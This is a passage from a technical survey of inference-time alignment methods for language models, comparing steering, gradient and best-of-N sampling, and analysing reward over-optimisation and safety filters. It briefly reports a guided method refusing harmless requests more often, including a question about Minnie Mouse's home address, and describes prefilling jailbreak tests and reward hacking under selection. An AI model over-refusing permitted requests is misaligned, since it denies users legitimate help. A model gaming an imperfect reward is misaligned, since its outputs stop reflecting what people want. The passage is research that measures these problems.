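| RE-Control | Pre-logits, a new shift for every prefix | Gradient of a value function | Value function | Not needed |
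| SEA | Logits of the whole response | Gradients of the reward model and base model | None | Needed |
| GGRO | Single tokens where the base model is uncertain | Gradient of the reward model, then its scores | None | Needed |

### RE-Control: climbing a learned value function

*Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RE-Control, the closest predecessor of AISP. Its value function is a network of two or three layers that takes the current pre-logit as input and predicts the reward of the finished response. For training, the base model generates one response to each prompt, and the reward model scores it. This took 161,000 examples for HH-RLHF and 349,000 for SHP. The target at the last token is the score, and the target at each earlier token is the network's own prediction at the next token. As in controlled decoding, the network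 therefore learns the expected reward if the base model finishes the response unaided, so it undervalues the same risky but promising openings.

At each token, the sampler starts with a shift u of zero and repeats the step

u ← u + η × (gradient of the value function at z + u)

where z is the pre-logit and η the step size. For Vicuna 7B on HH-RLHF, it takes 30 steps with η = 0.5. No penalty appears in the update, so only the small size and number of the steps keep the model near its usual behaviour.

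RE-Control computes each shift from the current pre-logit, so it can favour c after A and d after B, which AISP's fixed shifts cannot do. But the gradient may not point towards the next token that would most improve the answer. In the training data, a promising pre-logit usually came after promising text, so the gradient may point towards pre-logits typical of such text, even though a shift changes only the next token. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that a rigorous value function would also use the model's stored information about earlier tokens, but they found the pre-logit sufficient in practice.

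With Vicuna on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 judged RE-Control's answers better than the dataset's preferred responses 75.6% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the unguided model and 74.6% for controlled decoding. With only 300 prompts, the lead over controlled decoding could easily be due to chance. The lead was larger with Llama 3 8B on SHP, at 71.0% against 64.0%. When the sampler took too many steps, diversity and coherence fell almost to zero.

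In tests by Kanai and colleagues, RE-Control scored below both AISP and best-of-1024 in all 12 settings. With Llama 3 8B and UltraRM on SHP, its average reward was −9.28, compared with −1.39 for AISP. Much of the gap comes from comparing a single response with the best of 1,024. Even in Kong and colleagues' own experiment, RE-Control raised Vicuna's average reward on SHP only from −5.68 to −5.38. With the same base and reward models, best-of-1024 reached −1.78 in Kanai and colleagues' tests.

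The steering also seems to have been too weak in some experiments and too strong in others. On SHP with Llama and UltraRM, RE-Control's divergence from the base model was only 0.17, so it barely steered. On HH-RLHF with Eurus, its text collapsed with all three base models, and with Gemma its diversity score was 0.00003. Kanai and colleagues tuned the value function's training but otherwise kept the published settings. A fixed η produces larger shifts when the rewards have a larger scale, and Eurus's scores vary far more than UltraRM's. This may explain the collapse, although Eurus caused none on SHP.

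*Pref-CTRL* (2026) keeps RE-Control's network and gradient steps but changes the training. It adds a margin loss and a regulariser, both computed from the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses, so the value function learns directly from the comparisons as well as from the reward model's scores.

### MISVO: a policy gradient for the shifts

MISVO adds one shift per position to the pre-logits, as AISP does, but it adds no noise and draws tokens at random from the shifted distribution. All shifts start at zero. In each round the model writes K responses, and the update at position t is

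g_t = average over responses of (r_i − r̄_i) × Wᵀ(e_i − p_i)

u_t ← u_t + η × (g_t − β F_t u_t)

r_i is the reward of response i, and r̄_i is the average reward of the other responses in the round. The vector p_i holds the next-token probabilities at position t, and e_i has a 1 for the token the model drew and 0 for all others. The direction Wᵀ(e_i − p_i) raises the log probability of that token fastest. The shift therefore moves towards the tokens of responses whose reward is above r̄_i and away from the tokens of those whose reward is below it. Like AISP, MISVO returns the best response from all rounds.

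This is a policy gradient, the kind of estimate PPO uses, but applied to the shifts instead of the model's weights. It needs no derivative of the reward, so the reward could come from a unit test or a human rating. If all the responses in a round get the same reward, g_t is zero and only the penalty acts on the shift, so MISVO avoids AISP's random drift in such rounds.

### Why the length of a shift is a poor penalty

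The matrix F_t in the update is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to a shift in each direction. The penalty is β times the sum of ½ u_tᵀF_t u_t over all positions. At a single prefix, ½ u_tᵀF_t u_t equals half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its base probability, so a shift that raises all logits equally adds no penalty.

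For example, suppose the pre-logit has two entries and the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their rows in W are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). The shift (0.5, 0) raises A's logit by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.5, while (0, 0.5) raises only C's. Both shifts have length 0.5. The table, calculated from these definitions, compares their effects with those of shifts ten times as long.

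| Shift | New probabilities of A, B and C | True KL divergence | Fisher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.72, 0.26, 0.02 | 0.109 | 0.123 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.48, 0.48, 0.03 | 0.0034 | 0.0025 |
| (5, 0) | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.71 | 12.3 |
| (0, 5) | 0.12, 0.12, 0.75 | 2.39 | 0.25 |

The two short shifts differ in divergence by a factor of about 32. A penalty on length would be the same for both, whereas the Fisher estimate is roughly right for each. The Fisher estimate fails for the long shifts. It is 50 times as large for the move towards A as for the move towards C, although the move towards C changes the distribution more. A penalty based on this estimate would therefore be much too small for a long shift towards a rare token.

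Entesari and colleagues' guarantee has the same limitation. Their Theorem 2 shows that, for a fixed response length, F_t u_t matches the gradient of the whole response's KL divergence up to an error that shrinks with the square of the shift. Halving a small shift halves the gradient but cuts the bound on the error to a quarter. The error arises because MISVO computes F_t at zero shift, averages it over prefixes generated by the base model rather than the steered one, and ignores how a changed token affects the divergence of later tokens. The theorem does not guarantee accuracy when shifts are large or errors build up over many rounds. One constant in the bound contains the square root of the vocabulary size, which is about 358 for 128,000 tokens.

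### MISVO's results

MISVO's results come from the same experiments as the independent test of AISP in the previous section. The table gives MISVO's scores and its lead over the two other methods. For code, it again uses the better of AISP's two settings.

| Base model | SHP reward | Lead over best-of-N | Lead over AISP | Tests passed | Lead over best-of-N | Lead over AISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
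| LFM2.5 1.2B | 9.29 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 73.9% | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.56 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 76.1% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.80 | 1.02 | −0.27 | 73.3% | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.25 | 0.44 | 0.25 | not tested | – | – |

Entesari and colleagues report that MISVO earned the highest average reward in six of seven settings, including a tie with best-of-N on code with Llama. AISP scored highest in the seventh. The code test had 120 problems, and MISVO led best-of-N by at most about four of them. Its code scores also varied by two to three points between runs with two of the three models. On SHP, the same reward model guided the search and scored the result, so MISVO's leads there do not show that people would prefer its answers.

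The test on 100 SHP prompts that measured AISP's divergence with LFM2.5 also compared several penalties for MISVO.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| MISVO with the Fisher penalty | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| MISVO without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | not measured |
| MISVO with a direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| MISVO with a penalty on length | 8.39 | 0.9 |

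The Fisher penalty cut the divergence to less than a third without lowering the reward. The resulting divergence of 47.5 is still large, since best-of-256 cannot exceed 4.6 by the formula given earlier. The length penalty's poor result is weak evidence against that kind of penalty, because its weight was evidently high enough to prevent almost any steering. With so little steering, that version should have matched best-of-256, but it scored half a point lower, so some other difference in the setup probably affected the scores too.

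The accuracy of the Fisher matrix does not seem to explain MISVO's success. In a separate run with only one random seed, recomputing the matrix with steered text and steered probabilities, which brings it closer to the true divergence, lowered the reward from 9.26 to 8.92.

### SEA: moving the whole response at once

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, argue that choosing among sampled responses fails when the base model rarely writes a good one. Their method, Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA), represents a response by the logits at all its positions and changes them together. It starts from a response by the base model and repeats the step

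Y ← Y + η × gradient of [ log p(Y | x) + r(x, Y)/β ] + random noise

where Y stands for all the logits. Apart from a constant, the expression in brackets is the log probability of the response under the tilted distribution. (As printed in the paper, the update has a minus sign that would lower the reward, contrary to the description around it.) After a fixed number of steps, SEA converts the logits back into text.

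Text is made of discrete tokens, so the reward can't be differentiated directly with respect to it. SEA uses a standard workaround called a straight-through estimator. It computes the reward using only the most likely token at each position, but computes the gradient as if each position held a smooth mixture of tokens. The reward model has to accept the base model's logits as input, so the two models need the same vocabulary.

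The noisy updates are a form of Langevin dynamics, which samples from a smooth distribution if it takes many small steps and the size of the noise matches the step size. SEA does not meet these conditions because it stops early, its noise does not depend on η, and its target is a distribution over discrete texts. It is better described as a noisy search for high-reward text than as a sampler for p_β.

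Because SEA changes all positions together, it can repair a bad opening, such as "Sure, here's a detailed guide" in response to a dangerous request. Token-by-token methods cannot revise an opening they have already generated. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, Llama 3.2 1B gave harmful answers to 66% without guidance, 44% with best-of-64 and 26% with ARGS. Yuan and colleagues report that SEA achieved relative improvements over the second-best method of up to 77.5% on AdvBench and up to 16.4% on competition mathematics, though the mathematics test had only 200 problems.

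### GGRO: intervening at uncertain tokens

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* presents GGRO, which uses the reward model's gradient at only a few positions. The base model writes normally until the entropy of its next-token probabilities passes a threshold, typically 1.5. GGRO then proceeds as follows:

1. A backward pass through the reward model estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, how much the reward would change if that token stood at this position.
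2. GGRO inserts the token with the best estimate, called a nudging token, and the base model continues to the next uncertain position.
3. GGRO repeats the process a few times, using the latest version of the segment to choose a new nudging token.
4. The reward model scores all the versions, and GGRO keeps the best.

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but swapping one token for another is a large change, so the estimates in step 1 can be wrong. Scoring the finished segments in the last step catches some of these errors.

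The main safety test used a prefilling attack, in which the attacker supplies the beginning of a harmful answer and the model has to continue it. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, a helpfulness score out of 10 assigned by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The base models were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, both from 2024.

| Method | Attacks, 8B | Helpfulness, 8B | MMLU-Pro, 8B | Attacks, 3B | Helpfulness, 3B | MMLU-Pro, 3B |
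|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 54.0% | 8.03 | 44.1% | 67.8% | 7.66 | 39.5% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 8.67 | 52.5% | 65.9% | 8.11 | 44.2% |
| CARDS | 35.6% | 8.41 | 50.3% | 60.5% | 7.71 | 40.1% |
| SEA | 42.2% | 7.34 | 49.9% | 64.1% | 6.89 | 30.7% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 8.75 | 54.0% | 59.4% | 8.11 | 44.6% |

GGRO is clearly ahead only on attacks against the 8B model. When the base model chose the tokens at the same positions without the gradient, the attack success rate rose from 26% to 38%, while MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. So the gradient helped most where the base model's own output rarely contained refusals. With GGRO, the model also refused more harmless requests than with best-of-64 (3.6% against 0.4%), including a question about Minnie Mouse's home address.

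SEA made both models safer but less helpful than they were without guidance, and it lowered the 3B model's MMLU-Pro score by almost nine points. The GGRO paper attributes this to incoherent text, which could plausibly result from updating every logit with an unreliable gradient.

### When to use importance weights and when to use gradients

The choice often depends on which parts of the models are accessible. SEA and GGRO need the reward model's weights and a vocabulary shared with the base model, so they cannot be used when the reward comes from unit tests, human raters or a commercial service. AISP and MISVO can use such rewards, but they need the base model's hidden states, which GGRO does not require.

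Where both kinds of method can run, gradients provide far more information per response than sampling does. AISP's new mean combines only 32 noise sequences. In over 500,000 dimensions, even the best combination of 32 random vectors has a cosine of about 0.008 with any direction fixed in advance, including the one that raises the reward fastest. A backward pass estimates the slope in all directions at once. MISVO falls in between because it calculates exactly how a shift affects each token's probability and uses samples only to learn which tokens did well.

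Importance weights are computed from the scores of finished responses, so they avoid the errors that occur when a gradient wrongly predicts the effect of changing a whole token. They suit cases where the base model already produces some good responses and there is enough compute to sample many. Gradients are more useful when good responses are too rare to sample, as in the prefilling attack, provided the method checks the resulting text, as GGRO does. Neither AISP's experiments nor GGRO's included the other method, so we don't know how they compare on the same task. MISVO's results make it at least as strong a candidate as AISP among methods that need only scores, particularly for code.

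## When the reward model is wrong

A reward model only estimates what people want, so its score can keep rising while true quality falls. This over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, can happen even when the reward model is accurate on average, because choosing the highest of many scores favours responses whose scores are too high.

Suppose a base model writes three kinds of response, and the reward model scores 99% of them correctly:

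| Kind of response | Base probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Overrated | 1% | −1 | 2 |

Best-of-N returns an overrated response whenever the sample contains one. Quality therefore rises at first, as good responses replace ordinary ones, and then falls:

| N | Chance of an overrated response | Average score | Average quality |
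|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.92 | −0.85 |

Some errors do much less damage. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, best-of-100 raises the average score by 3.55σ, and half of that is a real gain in quality. In this case, more samples keep improving quality, although the score overstates the gain. Quality falls only when the highest scores come more often from error than from real quality.

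### Fluent answers that score well and lose

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes over-optimisation from over-steering. In over-steering, a very small β pushes sampling so far from the base model that the text breaks down. The reward also falls, so the problem can be detected from the reward alone. In over-optimisation, the reward rises, so detecting the problem requires a second measure of quality.

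They produced over-optimisation with ARGS, which scores the unfinished response with each candidate token appended. The base model was Qwen3 8B, from 2025, and the prompts were 1,000 test dialogues from HH-RLHF. They strengthened the steering by lowering β from 2 to 0.5, and GPT-4 compared 300 of the answers with the unguided model's. They saw no over-optimisation at β = 2. With stronger steering, the average reward rose, but GPT-4 preferred the unguided answer in more than 60% of comparisons.

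Capping each token's reward at 5 or 2 lowered the average reward but raised the win-or-tie rate at the stronger settings. With the cap at 2, over-optimisation did not appear even at β = 0.5. This does not show that a cap is better than gentler steering, since ARGS without a cap was also fine at β = 2. Some of the errors may come from ARGS scoring unfinished text as if it were complete, and a better reward model for full answers would not fix that.

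A cap helps by limiting how far the rewards can move the output. If every reward lies between 0 and B, the multiplier exp(r/β) is at most exp(B/β), and Z(x) is at least 1. Tilting therefore makes no response more than exp(B/β) times as likely, so the divergence of the tilted distribution is at most B/β. The experiment only loosely matches this calculation, because it capped rewards only from above and because the divergence can build up from token to token.

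Capping also hides real differences, since all responses above the cap count the same. On the SHP dataset, it lowered the average reward of controlled decoding from 3.10 to 2.96. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore propose a smooth step, which maps rewards well below a threshold to nearly 0 and rewards well above it to nearly B. They prove that a sharp step is optimal for rewards limited to between 0 and B, with the threshold equal to the average reward that the steered model achieves. In GPT-4's comparisons, the smooth version won or tied against the unshaped methods about 67% of the time on average. But the proof treats the learned reward as the user's true preference, so the threshold cannot correct the reward model's errors, and only B limits their effect.

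### Does staying close to the base model prevent it?

The divergence penalty in the standard objective has a similar rationale, though each step of the argument can fail. The penalty keeps the output near the base model's usual text, where the reward model should be accurate. With a suitable β, quality should therefore improve before the reward model's errors outweigh the gains.

The penalty may measure the wrong distance. AISP's penalty on the size of its noise is an obvious case, but KL divergence can also stay small while steering greatly increases the reward model's average error. Suppose sampling moves 10% of the probability onto a set of responses that the base model produces one time in a million. The KL divergence is only about 1.06, less than that of best-of-10. If the reward model overrates these responses by 1,000 points and is otherwise exact, its root-mean-square error is 1 under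 the base model, but its average error after steering is 100.

The χ² divergence reacts much more strongly to such shifts. It is the base model's average of (q/p)², minus one, where q is the steered distribution and p the base model's. In the example it is about 10,000. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error under q ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error under p

so a limit on χ² also limits the damage, whatever form the errors take. A limit on KL gives no such guarantee unless very large errors are extremely rare.

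Setting β is also difficult, because the best value depends on errors that nobody has measured. If β is too small, the reward model's errors dominate, and if it is too large, the base model's faults remain. Wang, Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the neutral answer at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. At β = 1, the tilted distribution is still left-leaning 77% of the time. Changing the rewards to 3 and 0 cuts this to 31%. With only two responses, this change has the same effect as dividing β by three, so β = 1 was too large for this prompt, though another prompt may need a different value.

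Finally, the reward model may be wrong about responses that the base model already produces. In the opening example, an overrated response appears once in every hundred draws, and distance from the base model does not distinguish it from a good response that is also uncommon. Staying close to the base model limits how often the sampler picks the overrated response, but also how often it picks good ones.

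### Is best-of-N good enough?

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-N needs a correction. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) judge a method by its expected true reward. They construct cases in which best-of-N falls short of a better policy by at least about 0.17 × ε√N, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's responses. The construction relies on a response that has a probability of at least 3/N under the base model and so appears among N draws at least 95% of the time. If its probability is exactly 3/N, its score can be wrong by ε√(N/3) without pushing the overall error above ε, so quadrupling N doubles the possible loss.

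They propose a more pessimistic sampler that replaces the KL penalty with a χ² penalty. The best distribution is then

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × max(0, r(x, y) − t)

where the threshold t depends on the strength of the penalty. The weights grow in proportion to the score's lead over t, whereas the tilted distribution's weights grow exponentially. With a fixed penalty, drawing more samples no longer leads to over-optimisation.

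In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge best-of-N more favourably. Block co-wrote both papers, which reach different conclusions because they use different measures. Multiplying all scores by ten changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-N chooses. And if labellers only compare answers, a true numerical reward may not exist. Sriraman and Block therefore use win rate, the probability that an answer beats one drawn from the base model, with a tie counting as half.

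Let δ be the chance that the reward model puts two of the base model's responses in the wrong order. Up to a constant, best-of-N's shortfall in win rate against a better policy π is at most

N × δ × log(1/δ) + E_M, where M = N / log(1/δ)

E_M is the amount by which π's probability exceeds M times the base model's, summed over all responses. It represents good answers that are too rare for N draws to find. Increasing N shrinks this term but enlarges the first one, which represents errors. Sriraman and Block prove that, in the worst case, no method limited to sampling and scoring can do much better than the best balance between the two, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal.

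The two results are compatible because win rate limits how much any one answer can lower the score. A catastrophic answer counts as one loss, just like an answer slightly worse than its rival. Win rate is a reasonable measure for casual conversation, but expected reward is a better one where a single answer can cause serious harm. If answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures agree, and Huang and colleagues also find a well-tuned best-of-N optimal. According to Sriraman and Block, it mostly beat the pessimistic sampler in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, or matched it with fewer samples.

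Neither theory gives a practical way to choose N. With δ = 5%, N × δ reaches 1 at 20 samples, and a bound above 1 is uninformative because a win rate cannot fall by more than 1.

Even when judged by win rate, best-of-N over-optimises if N is too large. Sriraman and Block's variant draws N responses, keeps the best-scoring fraction 1/M, and returns one of these at random. With M fixed, increasing N makes the cut-off more accurate without making the selection more extreme. The table applies each rule to the three kinds of response in the opening example, assuming a very large sample for every rule except best-of-16.

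| Rule | Average score | Chance of an overrated response | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution, β = 0.4 | 1.17 | 41% | −0.07 |
| Linear weights, t = 0 | 1.17 | 17% | 0.67 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.99 | 15% | 0.55 |
| Random choice from the top tenth | 1.10 | 10% | 0.80 |

The first two rules have the same score, but much of the tilted distribution's score comes from overrated responses. Its KL divergence is the smaller of the two, 1.6 against 2.2, but its χ² divergence is nearly twice as large, 17 against 9. The tilted distribution minimizes KL divergence for a given score, and here the way to raise the score with the least KL divergence is to put more probability on overrated responses.

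Choosing from the top tenth works well because the example suits it. Choosing from the top hundredth would return only overrated responses, so M needs tuning just as N does. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice wherever people can tune N. They also prove that the χ² sampler can fall much further short in win rate than their variant.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) replaces scores with pairwise comparisons, because a population can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single score can represent. The method uses a preference model to compare every pair of sampled responses, then finds a random mixture of responses that no single candidate beats more than half the time. Its shortfall is at most three times the preference model's error multiplied by a measure of how poorly the base model covers the possible responses, which equals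 one divided by the probability of the base model's least likely response. This measure is so large for ordinary text that the bound is of little use for language models, although the method did improve on the base model on three preference datasets.

### Letting the scores decide how cautious to be

If the overrated responses in the example were really as good as their score of 2, the ranking would reverse, with best-of-256 averaging a quality of 1.92 and the top tenth only 1.10. How cautious to be therefore depends on the prompt.

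Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use the distribution of scores to choose how strongly to favor high rewards. They scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and describe the top of the distribution with a number κ, where the chance of a response scoring within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). At κ = 0.25, only one response in 10,000 comes within 0.1 of the maximum, and the average score is 0.20. Finding an excellent response takes an extensive search, so they recommend a rule close to best-of-N. At κ = 5, 63% of responses come that close, and the average is already 0.83. Further search can improve the score only a little, but scoring errors can still determine which of the many high-scoring responses is selected, so they recommend caution.

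Hsu and colleagues estimate κ for each prompt with the Hill estimator, a standard tool that uses only the most extreme values in a sample. They then choose the penalty from the Tsallis divergences, a family that includes both KL and χ², so the weights can vary between exponential and linear. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

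However, judging whether the highest scores are right takes information beyond the scores themselves. The example has the same distribution of scores whether its top 1% is excellent or terrible, so the method would treat both cases alike. The shape of the distribution indicates only how much a search could gain if the scores were accurate.

### Evidence from questions with known answers

Exam questions have known answers, so anyone can compare the reward with accuracy. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* does this on the validation set of MMLU-Pro, with Llama 3.1 8B as the base model and the 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward model. As best-of-N went from 2 to 48 samples, its accuracy rose and then fell, while its reward kept rising. GGRO inserts tokens chosen using the reward model's gradient. As it went from one to eight refinement steps, its accuracy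 rose steadily, while its reward rose moderately and then levelled off.

One explanation is that GGRO optimises the reward less. It compares only a handful of versions of each short segment, so it seldom reaches the extreme scores at which the reward model's errors dominate. Comparing the methods at equal reward would show whether the gradient makes the search more robust. The loss was partial, at least on the main test, where best-of-64 still clearly beat the unguided model. Faria and Smith saw a similar reversal in school mathematics, but only with far more samples.

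Known answers can also be used to correct the weights. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines several models by raising each one's probability for a response to its own power and multiplying the results. A reward model enters the product as exp(r), so its power plays the role of 1/β. The method, SLOP, fits all the powers on a small set of examples for which the true reward is known. A power can be negative, in which case a higher probability or reward from that model lowers the response's combined weight.

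The first test of SLOP used a deliberately faulty reward on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with images. The base model, LLaVA-1.5 7B from 2023, was right 66.1% of the time when it always picked its most likely answer. The artificial reward pointed to a wrong answer at an adjustable rate. The test used 200 questions for calibration and 4,041 for evaluation. SLOP relied on the reward when the reward was accurate, and on the base model as the reward got worse. When the reward's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, SLOP gave it a negative power, because a reward that is wrong more often than chance helps to rule answers out.

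The second test used school mathematics questions (GSM8K), again with 200 for calibration. Each of four small language models in turn generated up to 200 candidate answers, and all four scored them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over different numbers of candidates.

| Model writing the answers | Single sample | Best of the best-of-N rules | SLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
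| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

SLOP was ahead by one to three points except when Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest model, generated the answers. Much of its success came from learning which models to rely on. When Gemma generated the answers, SLOP gave Phi-3.5-mini a power of 33.9 and Gemma itself a power of nearly zero.

Adding more reward models helps most when they make different mistakes. In a simple case with two possible answers and normally distributed scores, four experts that are each right 84% of the time are right 98% of the time when combined, provided their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combination is right only 90% of the time, and adding more such experts would never raise this above 92%. Reward models trained on the same preference data are likely to share errors,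 so averaging them offers less protection than averaging the same number of independent models.

Calibration also misses rare faults. If a fault affects one prompt in 1,000, a calibration set of 200 prompts has an 82% chance of containing no example of it. For open-ended requests, the true reward in the calibration set has to come from people or from another model, which has its own errors.

### Putting a price on harm

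Instead of fixing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in advance, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* sets the weight on harm so that the output meets a stated limit. Its method, LARA, uses a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm. The objective is still reward minus divergence, but the average cost must not exceed a limit τ. The solution is the tilted distribution for the combined reward

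r(x, y) − λ × c(x, y)

where λ is the price of one unit of harm. Suppose that a base model gives a harmful answer, with reward 2 and cost 1, as often as a refusal with reward and cost 0. If β = 1 and the average cost may be at most 0.2, the harmful answer's odds must fall to 1 to 4. This requires 2 − λ = log(1/4), so λ is 3.39.

For real prompts, LARA samples responses from the base model on a small calibration set and estimates the average cost at different values of λ. Raising λ never raises the average cost of the tilted distribution, so a binary search finds the smallest λ that meets the limit. The paper also bounds the error of this estimate, but the bound is far too loose to guide practice. If β, the search range for λ, and the largest possible reward and cost are all 1, bringing one of the bound's terms below 0.1 would take about 240 million responses per prompt.

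The calculation applies to the tilted distribution over whole responses. Best-of-N only approximates that distribution, but in tests with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, the calibrated price brought Best-of-N's average cost to the limit, and lower prices put it over. For tokenwise methods, the price is only a rule of thumb. ARGS and the reward model trained on prefixes were less helpful than the base model in the Llama test, and GPT-4o-mini rated controlled decoding the best of the tokenwise methods.

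On 1,024 test prompts scored by public reward and cost models, best-of-N with λ = 0.6 gave Llama the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness of any inference-time method. Safe RLHF, which trains the weights under the same kind of limit, did better still. But when GPT-4o-mini rated the answers, best-of-N's ratings for both qualities hardly changed with λ. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to merge the two qualities, since its ratings for them had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the public models. Another possibility is that λ mostly affects features that change learned cost models' scores but not other judges' ratings.

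Even a perfectly calibrated λ limits only the average cost, so LARA can give very harmful answers to a few prompts and still meet the limit if its other answers are harmless enough.

### When a safety filter makes mistakes

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show that returning the best-scoring response that passes a safety filter can multiply the filter's mistakes. This can happen even though a filter seems stricter, because it rejects every response that a safety model classifies as unsafe, however helpful it is.

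In the simplest example, 39% of responses are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe but pass by mistake, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The safe responses have a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe responses and 1.0 for unsafe ones. About 2% of the returned responses are unsafe with one draw, and 99.96% are unsafe with 8,192 draws. Those 8,192 draws include about 3,200 safe candidates and only about 80 unsafe ones, but the reward model gives the 'best' unsafe candidate a score of around 2.6, compared with around 1.5 for the best safe one.

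Wachi and colleagues prove that if unsafe responses that pass the filter dominate the very highest scores, the share of unsafe answers approaches 100% as N grows. This is true no matter how few unsafe responses pass the filter, so a filter's average accuracy does not show whether a large search is safe.

The effect was much milder with real models. Qwen2.5 7B generated 256 responses to each of 714 harmful prompts, Llama Guard 3 filtered them, and a separate classifier labeled answers as safe or unsafe. The table shows how often the returned answer was unsafe when each of two reward models ranked the same filtered responses.

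| | Beaver reward model | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Best of 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Of which no safe response had passed | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Of which an unsafe response outscored every safe one | 11.7% | 5.3% |

Searching longer made the answers less safe with Beaver and safer with Skywork. The filter's errors were the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the ranking. The classifier also makes mistakes, so the absolute rates are uncertain.

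Wachi and colleagues also tested a cautious version that applies a χ² penalty to the responses that pass the filter. For any N, the penalty limits how much selection can add to the filter's errors, but the limit is loose. If 1% of the responses that pass are unsafe, a χ² divergence of 1 still allows up to 11% unsafe answers. With Beaver, the penalty kept the unsafe share closer to its starting level. With Skywork, the cautious version returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain best-of-256, because the ranking was reducing unsafe answers and the penalty weakened that effect.

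## What it costs compared with training

Fine-tuning is done once, whereas guided sampling adds work to every answer. The comparison includes training the guide (the reward or value model that steers), the arithmetic for each token of output, memory, and the time a user waits. A method can need little of one and a lot of another. AISP, for example, requires no training, but a user waits for 32 rounds of generation.

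### Training the guide

GenARM and PARM don't change the base model, but each still needs its own training run. To steer the Tulu 2 models, Xu and colleagues trained all the weights of a 7B guide for three epochs. Smaller guides take less compute to train. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained value models of up to 4 billion parameters on about 117,000 responses, and each model took a few hours on a single H200 GPU. ARGS, best-of-N and AISP can use any published reward model, so they need no training if a suitable one exists.

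With three objectives, PARM has a third of GenARM's trainable parameters, but one epoch of its training takes about as much computation as training GenARM's guides one after another. This is because PARM draws a separate batch of comparisons for each objective at every step and runs the guide on all of them.

### Arithmetic per output token

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, one multiplication and one addition. Unguided generation from a base model with P parameters takes about 2P operations per token. The table gives approximate formulas for the guided methods, where G is the number of parameters in the guide. The last column shows the total for a 70B base model with 7B guides, as a multiple of unguided generation.

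| Method | Operations per output token | Example | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM or PARM, one guide | 2P + 2G | – | 1.1 |
| GenARM, k objectives | 2P + 2kG | k = 3 | 1.3 |
| ARGS, c candidates | 2P + 2cG | c = 10 | 2.0 |
| Transfer-Q, c completions of L tokens | 2P + 2cL(P + G) | c = 10, L = 20 | 221 |
| Best-of-N | 2N(P + G) | N = 16 | 17.6 |
| AISP, n responses in each of R rounds | 2nR(P + G) | n = R = 32 | 1,126 |

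The formulas assume that the software stores its intermediate results, so that neither model processes the same text twice. They leave out the prompt and the extra compute that attention needs on long texts. The compute for CARDS is about 2A(P + G), where A is the average number of drafts per accepted segment, so it rises with the reward the user asks for.

Inference compute differs most between methods that generate one response and methods that generate many. A small guide adds little compute to that of a large base model, as long as the base model generates each token only once. Best-of-N and AISP generate many responses, which multiplies the base model's compute, so using a smaller guide hardly reduces the total.

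### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

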